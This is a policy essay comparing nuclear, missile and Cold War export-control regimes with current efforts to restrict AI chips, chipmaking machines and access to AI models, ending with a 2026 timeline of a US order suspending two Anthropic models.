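A denial notification cannot stop goods that are already at sea. In May 2003 President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), whose members promise to help each other stop shipments related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Eleven countries published its non-binding principles that September. *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2003), a State Department brochure, lists their commitments, which included searching suspect ships in their own waters and, in appropriate cases, letting other states board ships that fly their flag. By December 2025, 116 states had endorsed the initiative, according to its *APER Joint Statement* (2025). Members hold joint exercises so that each country's navy, customs service and foreign ministry know whom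 to call. The most recent exercise mentioned in the statement took place off the coast near Tokyo.

The best-known seizure of this kind came in the PSI's first year. American and British intelligence learned that the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, would carry parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the Persian Gulf to Libya. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that German authorities were then told and the shipping company contacted. On 4 October 2003 the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. In one account, described in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and American military trucks took five of them to a guarded warehouse. The ship's manifest did not list the parts, so a routine paperwork check would have missed them.

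The seizure affected diplomacy with Libya, which had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States for six months but had not given a date for their experts to visit its weapons sites. The experts were there within two weeks of the seizure, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*, and in December Libya publicly gave up its programmes. The containers also gave the British and Americans something they could show the Libyans without exposing all their spies in the smuggling network. American diplomats had nothing similar to show when they accused DeepSeek of distillation.

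It is doubtful that the seizure was a success for the PSI, though Bush administration officials repeatedly called it one. *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (Boese, 2005) reports that John Wolf, the State Department's senior nonproliferation official at the time, said the operation was "separate" from the initiative and came from earlier work against the smugglers. Germany had also stopped such cargoes before the PSI existed. The case is good evidence that allies can act together within days of sharing secret intelligence, but it does little to show that they need a named initiative to do so.

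The operation missed another container from the same network, which reached Libya in March 2004, according to an expert familiar with the IAEA's investigation who spoke to Reuters (report carried by Business Recorder). Libya itself reported the container to the IAEA.

### Where the supplier groups failed

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and would not open its military nuclear sites to inspectors. The 1992 rule therefore barred members from selling it reactors. But President Bush had agreed on nuclear trade with India and needed the group's consent.

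Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland objected to the exemption in August. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the exemption, almost half the members proposed a total of about 50 changes. Washington accepted some and then lobbied hard. *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India* reports that Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, made at least two dozen calls in two days. According to Pacific Forum (2019), Bush reportedly telephoned the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, and the Chinese delegation did not attend the final day. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand seem to have held out longest. According to the Arms Control Association, they gave way after small changes to the text and a statement in which India's foreign minister repeated existing promises, including a halt to nuclear testing.

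There was a reasonable case for the exemption, since India agreed to separate its civil nuclear sites from its military ones, accept inspections at the civil sites, and follow the NSG's export rules. Critics thought it rewarded India for staying outside the treaty. The episode shows that requiring consensus protects a rule only while its defenders can withstand pressure to give in, which is a concern for small allies that disagree with Washington about AI.

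The consensus rule has also kept India out of the group itself. India and Pakistan declared in May 2016 that they would follow the guidelines, and both have applied to join. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the members have refused them each time because neither belongs to the NPT.

Members can also ignore or reinterpret the rules. Russia sold India nuclear fuel well before the exemption, which the United States called a clear violation of Russia's commitments, and the NSG had no way to stop the sale. In July 2020 the United States decided on its own to treat some large, slow drones as belonging to the MTCR's less sensitive category, partly to sell more of them (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, disputes among members have hindered every group to which Russia belongs. Even the Australia Group,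 where Russia has no veto, has had no major reform in ten years, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025).

Suppliers outside the groups pose a different problem. The parts on the *BBC China* came from a network run by A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. He had built it to buy equipment for Pakistan's programme and then used it to sell the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Pakistan wasn't in the NSG, and a factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, so supplier group members had no chance to refuse sales for which nobody had sought a licence from them.

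Still, the groups have probably had some effect. Specialists told GAO that the MTCR had helped end or delay missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, and that the Australia Group had pushed some buyers towards less efficient ways of making chemical weapons. GAO added that governments had also used other tools, so nobody can say how much of this was due to the groups.

### What a wrong warning costs

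Governments can also quickly share a warning and act on it together when the warning is false. On 5 February 2003, US secretary of state Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons and was still trying to build nuclear ones. The claim about laboratories rested mainly on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence had questioned him and passed on reports, but it would not let American officers question him. He later admitted making the story up.

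Powell based the nuclear claim partly on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. He said most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but acknowledged that others disagreed. Those others included specialists at the US Energy Department, who knew the most about centrifuges. On 7 March the head of the IAEA told the Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and that the tubes appeared to be for rockets. The United States, Britain and others invaded Iraq two weeks later. They never found the stockpiles or an active nuclear programme.

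Allied agreement made the evidence look stronger than it was. British intelligence also had reports about mobile laboratories, but these came largely from the same defector. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent belief that the laboratories exist, and each report is three times as likely to appear if they exist as if they don't. Three independent reports should raise her belief to about 87 per cent. If all three repeat one man's story, they count as a single report and should raise it only to about 43 per cent.

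The most obvious harm was the war itself, but allies also became harder to convince. In early 2022, the United States and Britain correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Several European governments doubted the warnings, partly because they remembered Iraq.

Governments could easily make the same mistake with AI. If one company tells five governments that a Chinese competitor copied its model, and each of them briefs a sixth, the sixth will hear one company's accusation five times. In June 2026, six Five Eyes cyber agencies claimed that AI would transform cyberattacks within months, but readers couldn't tell whether each agency had tested models or all six had read the same report. Governments that share a warning about AI should therefore say who produced the original evidence and whether anyone else has examined it. If the source's identity is secret, they can at least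 say how many separate sources there are.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear suppliers control goods that someone has to make, pack and ship, so the officials at Taranto could ask for five containers by number. But the weights of a large AI model fit on a few hard drives at most, and a thief can copy them over the internet without removing the original. Boarding ships does little to stop that kind of transfer, though the PSI's members did name AI in 2023 among the technologies that create new difficulties for them (Proliferation Security Initiative (2023)).

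A stolen model is also easier to use than a stolen centrifuge. RUSI notes that much of what Khan sold Libya barely left its packing crates, partly because Libya lacked the expertise to use it. Someone who obtains a model's weights needs suitable computers and some ordinary technical skill, and the model can help with the rest.

But this applies only to weights that have left the developer's control. A company that keeps its weights and sells access can cut off a customer at any time, which is more control than a seller of reactors ever has. Denial notifications might work quite well for this kind of access. Suppose an American company closes an account because the user kept asking how to make a virus more contagious. Today that user can go to a French company instead. If Washington notified Paris, the French company could at least look closely before accepting him. The practical problems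 would be false names, privacy law and the risk of blacklisting a legitimate vaccine researcher, who would need a way to appeal.

Supplier groups also work better when there are few suppliers and most of them belong. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, mostly in the United States and China, so AI looks promising in this respect. But everyone who downloads an openly released model becomes another potential supplier. A group that included only America's allies would also leave out the Chinese developers, who could act like the sixth country in the example above. The Australia Group has been useful without Russia or China, mainly by making weapons slower and more expensive to build. For AI, a delay of some months might still give a water company time to fix its software before attackers get an equally capable model.

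Agreed lists suit AI badly. A missile's range and payload are measurable, and the MTCR's basic threshold still makes sense after nearly forty years. Even so, the NSG took three years, from 2010 to 2013, to review its lists and agree on 54 changes, and GAO found that some governments needed up to a year to put such changes into law. A three-year review of AI that began at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023 would have ended just before the agent broke into the Medicare website.

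The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Distillation weakens any such threshold, because it can give a model similar abilities with much less training. Governments would do better to borrow the catch-all rule, which depends on what the user intends, and the Australia Group's "silence procedure", under which a change to a list takes effect if no member objects by a deadline. Brockmann reports that the group has occasionally used the procedure between meetings. It can't overcome a real disagreement, but it lets members make a change without waiting a year for the next meeting.

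Tests of AI models also differ from nuclear inspections. IAEA inspectors check a country's records against material they can weigh and seal. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, which helps it judge how much missing material is dangerous. A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can't rule that ability out, because a more skilled tester might succeed later. Inspectors can also enter a site because its government has signed a binding agreement, while most AI institutes can test unreleased models only if the company lets them.

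### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Støre compares the institution proposed in the Call for Control to the IAEA, a more ambitious model than a supplier group. Supplier groups coordinate export refusals but have no inspectors. The IAEA has inspectors, and it also helps countries use nuclear technology for medicine and electricity, which gave many of them a reason to accept inspections. According to Anews, AI researchers in Norway disagree about how serious the risks are and how fast AI is advancing, so even experts in Støre's own country may not agree that AI needs such an agency.

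Some scholars think AI policymakers can learn a lot from nuclear verification. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker argues that verifying an AI agreement could become as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control if governments prepare early. His argument applies mainly to AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. He thinks inspectors would need ways to check the hardware without exposing company secrets. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend nonproliferation for AI and want governments to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material.

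In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation as a strategy for AI. They argue that limits on who may have capable models would be very hard to enforce, because too many people know how to build them and the cost keeps falling. They also worry that such limits would leave society dependent on a few companies and more fragile if one failed. They would rather make society resilient to misuse, for example by better defending the systems that attackers target.

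The two sides are partly talking about different things. Baker is persuasive about the largest training runs, which inspectors could check because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about models that are already public or that a small team could build. Governments might therefore be able to control chips even if they can't control models that have already been released. Either way, they would still need to do the simplest thing that members of supplier groups do, which is to tell each other when they have refused a sale.

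Støre's proposal also faces a political problem because neither the United States nor China has signed the Call. When the IAEA opened in 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union were both members because each wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China might one day decide that they share an interest in keeping the most dangerous models away from everyone else.

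## Export controls on chips, and the Cold War precedent

Chips suit a supplier group better than AI models do, because they are physical goods and only a few companies make the best ones or the machines that produce them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. American and Japanese companies make much of the other essential equipment. The United States therefore needs its allies' help to keep this equipment from China. Since 2022 it has pressed them to give up some of the sales it bars American companies from making, although allied companies could instead take over that business.

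### What one supplier can do alone

In a hypothetical case, a buyer has ordered all 100 machines it wants from supplier A. A's government decides that the machines are dangerous in this buyer's hands and stops the sale. Supplier B, in an allied country, then takes an order for 80 similar machines, which is as many as it can make.

| | A sells | B sells | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody restricts sales | 100 | 0 | 100 |
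| Only A stops | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| A and B both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A acts alone, it loses 100 sales but denies the buyer only 20 machines, which is five lost sales for each machine denied. If B joins, A still loses 100 sales, but the buyer gets no machines. B has to give up 80 sales that it could easily have made.

Suppose each sale earns a profit of 1, and A's government values keeping one machine from the buyer at 3. If A acts alone, it keeps 20 machines from the buyer, a gain of 60, but loses 100 in profit, so the ban isn't worth it. With B's help, it keeps 100 machines from the buyer and gains 300 for the same loss. A could pay B 80 for its lost profit and still have a net gain of 120. A could also threaten B, for example by refusing to sell it parts. If B believes the threat and would lose more than 80 if A carried it out, B gives in and A pays nothing, though B now has a reason to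 look for parts elsewhere.

A's government could also show B's government evidence that the machines are dangerous. If B's government decides that keeping a machine from the buyer is worth more than 1, it will stop the sales without a payment or a threat. Outsiders would see B stop selling whether it was paid, threatened or persuaded, so they find it hard to tell why an ally agreed to a control.

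### CoCom

The Western allies faced this problem at the start of the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and several West European governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris, had no treaty, and got little publicity. By the end its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

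CoCom had three lists, covering arms, nuclear items, and industrial goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country could ask for an exception. Any other member could veto the sale of the more sensitive items. The supplier groups have a weaker rule, under which members only have to consult whoever refused a similar sale before.

The United States backed the lists with threats. Under the Battle Act of 1951, a country that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose its American aid, though presidents routinely waived the penalty. The allies still got much of the loosening they wanted. In 1954 Winston Churchill's government pushed through large cuts to the lists. In 1957 Britain dropped the tougher rules that CoCom applied to China, and most other members soon did the same.

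The United States sometimes acted outside the committee. In June 1982 President Reagan forbade European companies to use American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, even under contracts they had already signed. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany all objected, and Margaret Thatcher's government ordered British companies to ignore the ban. Reagan lifted it after five months.

A veto also cannot stop a sale if nobody asks for an exception. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, delivered advanced milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad, with control systems from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing them as a simpler model that CoCom did not restrict. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal told CoCom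 about the sale in 1985, but Japan did not confirm it until 1987. Members of the US Congress then smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years.

It is unclear how much damage the sale did. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived, partly because John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow, had revealed how easily the US Navy could hear them.

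Scholars disagree about whether CoCom worked. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, a Swedish economist, argued in *Western Economic Warfare, 1947–1967* (1968) that the United States had used its aid to force reluctant allies into the embargo, which had done little to hold back Soviet military power. Historians who later had access to government archives, such as Ian Jackson in *The Economic Cold War* (2001), think the allies, especially Britain, had much more influence over the lists. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno finds that CoCom's strength varied over time and depended largely on how well the United States led. The United States set a poor example in the 1970s by requesting a large share of the exceptions itself.

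Supporters and critics of export controls can cite the same evidence about their effect on the Soviet Union. In 1985 the CIA described a huge Soviet effort to buy or steal Western technology, which shows that the controls leaked, but also that Moscow found them inconvenient enough to spend heavily to get around them. The Soviet computer industry fell far behind, though central planning might have held it back anyway. A panel of the US National Academies estimated in 1987 that the controls had cost the American economy about $9 billion in 1985 alone.

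### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1996 its members and other countries, including Russia, started the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 current members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members report some of their sales and refusals to each other, but none can veto another's sale. If the Dutch government wants to license the sale of a chipmaking machine to China, the US government can object but can't use the arrangement to stop it.

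Wassenaar also works by consensus, so Russia can block any addition to the lists. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, members have agreed on few important changes. Several have instead written the proposals Russia blocked into their own laws. By late 2024 Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States had adopted very similar controls on quantum computers and some chip technology. The United States also lifted some licence requirements for countries that had adopted such controls. In 2025 the EU added items to its own list that Wassenaar members had not agreed to control.

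When countries adopt matching export controls individually, Russia can't block them as it can block changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's common list. But this is slower than changing the list, and it leaves out members that don't copy the new rules. A CoCom-style veto over exports to China is even less likely, because many Wassenaar members regard China as a customer.

### The Americans, the Dutch and the Japanese

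The dispute over chipmaking machines began during Trump's first term, when a Chinese customer ordered one of ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, Mike Pompeo took the matter to Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the export licence lapse, and ASML has not sold China an EUV machine since.

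On 7 October 2022 the United States went much further. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials immediately lost business that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still accept. The United States was now in A's position and had acted before B agreed.

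American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but published no text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in September. DUV is an older technology, but it can still make fairly advanced chips with enough extra steps. Neither government named China in its rules, but China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, days after the Dutch published their rules.

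The three sets of rules did not match. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over exports of two slightly older ASML models, the 1970i and the 1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. For almost a year ASML, a Dutch company, needed an American licence for these shipments. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own rules to both models and took over the licensing. Amuse on X treats this as proof that pressure works. It may be, but the Dutch also regained the power to decide, which they seem to care about as much as the sales.

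In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to foreign-made chipmaking equipment through BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule requires foreign companies to get an American licence to sell such equipment if they make it with certain American technology. A similar rule had cut Huawei off from chips in 2020. The 2024 rule exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea, Singapore or Israel.

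### Persuasion, pressure and payment

The Dutch and Japanese probably agreed for several reasons. The Dutch government had its own interests, telling parliament that it wanted to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid dependence on others, and preserve the country's technological lead. The intelligence about the EUV sale suggests that the Americans also tried to persuade the Dutch, though Rutte would have known that Washington had means other than persuasion.

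Washington's threat to ASML is credible because the company uses American parts, including light sources made in San Diego. The December 2024 exemption was partly a reward, but only because companies would otherwise have needed American permission. There seems to be no public evidence that the United States paid either government or its companies for lost sales. American subsidies for new chip factories created other customers for ASML and Tokyo Electron, but Congress would probably have approved the subsidies anyway.

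The scope of each agreement is the best evidence of what the allies believed. The Dutch accepted a ban on EUV machines in 2019 and have not tried to reverse it, even though a later American administration has allowed AI chip sales to China. They were slower to accept licensing for some DUV machines, and they oppose a ban that would cover nearly all of them. The Dutch government seems to share part of the American assessment and to have given way to pressure on some of the rest.

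### Older machines, servicing and the MATCH Act

Two disagreements remained after 2024. The Americans wanted to stop China from buying older DUV machines, and they wanted ASML to stop maintaining the machines it had already sold. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which deals with both. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes how the Senate version would work:

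1. The US government negotiates with allies for comparable restrictions.
2. It has 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90, to determine whether it has succeeded.
3. If it has exhausted diplomacy, and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department must impose the restrictions on foreign manufacturers itself.
4. At designated Chinese factories, even repairs and software updates need a licence, which the department would normally refuse.

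The House version sets a 240-day deadline and would not let the president accept allied rules that are weaker in practice, according to Amuse on X.

ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. A complete ban on servicing could cut its revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, cited in IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch foreign ministry called the US MATCH Act's reach into other countries "unacceptable" and said that each government should decide on its own exports. It prefers to judge sales case by case. In Beijing on 25 November, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said his government was focused on stopping the bill.

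France also strongly opposes the bill, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that allies should discuss and agree on export controls, not impose them on each other, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian report of a Politico story. The article also reports that he privately asked EU ministers to be discreet to avoid provoking Washington. It cites a senior European official who said the White House had answered the EU's complaints by saying that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration hadn't wanted it.

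The newsletter Amuse on X makes the best case against the bill from an American point of view. It argues that Trump can already tighten controls and offer concessions, and that Congress would weaken him by deciding in advance what an ally has to give up. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the newsletter wanted Trump to be free to make a deal.

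But a negotiator with fewer choices can be stronger, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If Trump can't grant Jetten an exception, Jetten has less reason to hold out for one. This works only if the Dutch give in before the deadline. Otherwise, the United States has to enforce its law against a company whose EUV machines American chipmakers can't buy anywhere else. In a similar position, Reagan backed down over the pipeline, though European companies today depend on American technology much more than they did then.

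Supporters of the bill argue that case-by-case licensing has let China buy a great many machines, and that any ally waiting for a voluntary agreement can keep selling until there is one. The Dutch have not really answered this argument. The bill's deadline is meant to discourage this delay, but it also gives Chinese factories up to eight months to place orders.

### Sorting countries into tiers

Controls on finished AI chips create a different problem with allies. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, so the United States worries less about competitors in allied countries than about those countries passing the chips on to China or renting them to Chinese companies.

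In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get practically none. Every other country faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though trusted companies had ways to get more. The rule also covered the weights of the most capable closed models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

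Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle group. Poland, a NATO ally that buys a lot of American weapons, was among them and protested. The European Commission said that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits, and that the bloc was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. It also objected that, because the EU is a single market, a data centre company could be free to expand in Germany but not across the border in Poland.

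On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says this came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The allies' protests probably mattered less than Nvidia's hard lobbying and the new president's dislike of his predecessor's rules. The administration promised a replacement but did not formally repeal the old rule until 19 November 2026, as BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms, and for those eighteen months companies were unsure which parts still applied.

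Meanwhile, the United States relaxed its own controls on China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200. One condition is that shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed half of those to American customers. Dutch officials could reasonably ask why ASML should give up selling older machines while Nvidia was selling fairly new chips. That objection is weaker now that Nvidia says it has stopped selling the H200 to China.

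### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip directly can rent one in a data centre in Malaysia, or buy it through a foreign subsidiary. In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance against sales to such subsidiaries. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said Chinese companies had been buying chips this way "very likely at scale", according to Freifeld's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

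The November rule also covers rented chips. A data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence for its advanced chips if it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. An Nvidia H100, an older chip that many companies still use, has a score of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, compared with the tens of thousands in a large AI data centre.

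The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone might divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt, so an American cloud company can fill a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean one can. Advocates of digital sovereignty complain about this disparity. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates needs licences too, except for transactions among approved companies, and that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for one of the rule's two trusted categories. The Commerce Department had eased controls on the Emirates only in July.

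A foreign government would also have had trouble finding the right people to lobby. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a sign of a split within the government. The law firm also notes BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export, and its request to Congress for a new law on the subject. According to Gibson Dunn, another law firm, the House passed such a bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when the firm wrote. A data centre company challenging the November rule in court can quote the bureau's earlier advice.

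Congress may soon add more controls. By early December, the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act had the approvals they needed to go into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China, and the Chip Security Act aims to make exported chips traceable. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed from the previous year's bill, but this time senators were angry about Nvidia's compliance with export controls, and the bills had advanced with few changes.

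### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica was supposed to be the cooperative part of this policy. Its members discuss minerals, energy, factories and investment as well as controls, so the United States can offer them something in return for restricting trade with China. The Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the EU joined in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026).

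On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) has the full text. The signatories describe two things that need protection:

- sensitive technologies, including software, materials and knowledge, that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage;
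- critical infrastructure, such as the ports, power supplies and communications networks that AI supply chains depend on.

They affirm that protecting these is "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up five working groups. The groups would cover policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and the security of AI itself.

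The declaration is much closer to the Prague Proposals on 5G than to CoCom. It contains no list of controlled goods, no duty to refuse a sale and no way to settle disputes. Its only statement on export controls is that cooperation is important in enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories will work together to stop theft and smuggling, which is a firmer commitment than the one in the declaration.

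Pax Silica could still become useful if its working groups produce something. When the Emirati news agency WAM published *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) three days later, the groups were still only proposed, and participants had discussed what they might deliver over the next six months. For example, a common definition of a suspicious chip order would help customs officers in Singapore and Dubai more than another statement about prosperity.

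The signatories also accepted President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", with a footnote explaining that for some participants it "refers to 'artificial intelligence'". American diplomats can now say that nine partners have used the term in a joint text, even if those partners say they meant artificial intelligence.

The declaration doesn't mention China, but Jiji Press reports that it was written with China in mind. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen four days later. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, repeated China's objection to exclusive groups.

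The timing was also awkward for Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, which signed a text about trusted partnership on the same day that Washington released the data centre rule, which put new restrictions on their companies. Their governments may have known about the rule in advance, and perhaps they signed partly in the hope of better treatment under it, but nobody has said so publicly.

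According to Anews, Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week. There seems to be no public report that any of them did. The many ministries involved may simply have been slow to approve it. But the Dutch were publicly fighting the MATCH Act that same week, and signing a declaration about trusted partners would have been strange while one of those partners was threatening to overrule their export licences. The Dutch absence matters because theirs is the one government that licenses ASML.

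### What the controls have done so far

The fullest figures are in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, which is sceptical of the MATCH Act. They suggest the controls have made advanced chips costly for China to produce but haven't stopped production.

Chinese companies bought about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024. They were mostly stocking up on machines that the rules still allowed or were about to restrict. By one estimate they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Much of this buying happened while the allies were negotiating, so the gaps between the American, Japanese and Dutch rules probably seriously weakened the policy.

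SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses these machines to make AI processors for Huawei. People in the industry estimate that about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. At that rate, SMIC would need twice as many wafers, and about twice as much machine time, to make the same number of usable chips. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers can't make their circuits smaller with the tools they have.

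Chinese toolmakers have meanwhile grown quickly. Bernstein estimates that their share of the Chinese market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Each machine they make reduces what the allies can deny China. Dassen argues that tighter controls would speed this up. He may be right, but he has an interest in saying so, and China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022. Pete Ricketts, the Republican senator who leads the campaign for the MATCH Act, argues instead that the West should stop selling China the equipment it is using to build its own industry.

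A ban on nearly all DUV machines would also affect products that have little to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it couldn't expand production without new machines. The Dutch have good reason to ask for narrower controls, but these are hard to design because a factory can use the same machine to make AI chips and chips for other products.

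The effect of the controls on AI models is harder to measure than their effect on chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. This is good evidence that the controls hurt, since he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. Yet DeepSeek kept releasing strong models, helped by efficient engineering and, if the American accusations are true, distillation. Nobody can say how good its models would have been with unlimited chips, and the same uncertainty applies to CoCom's effect on Soviet computers.

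The dispute over servicing may produce better evidence. IO+ reports that Chinese factories would produce fewer and fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining its machines. A lithography specialist who writes under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein expects a Chinese company to hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and learn from them. If Congress passes the MATCH Act and the Dutch don't give in, results from SMIC's factories should start to show around the end of 2028 which prediction was right.

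## Allies' access to American AI models

On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models. Customers in allied countries learned that they lose access to an online model as soon as the supplier closes their account, whereas a Chinese chipmaker that can't buy more ASML machines still has the ones in its factory.

The models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are versions of the same system. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public, with strong safeguards against using it for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted companies and agencies that use it to find and fix flaws in their software. The group had received an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April.

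### From release to ban and back

Most of the dates below come from two 2026 Anthropic publications, *Redeploying Fable 5* and *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | At 5.21 pm Washington time, Anthropic receives the order and disables both models for everyone |
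| 13–14 June | The British government asks the White House for an exemption |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the order |
| 17 June | G7 leaders discuss a "trusted partners" scheme at Evian |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask for the legal basis and the evidence |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again |
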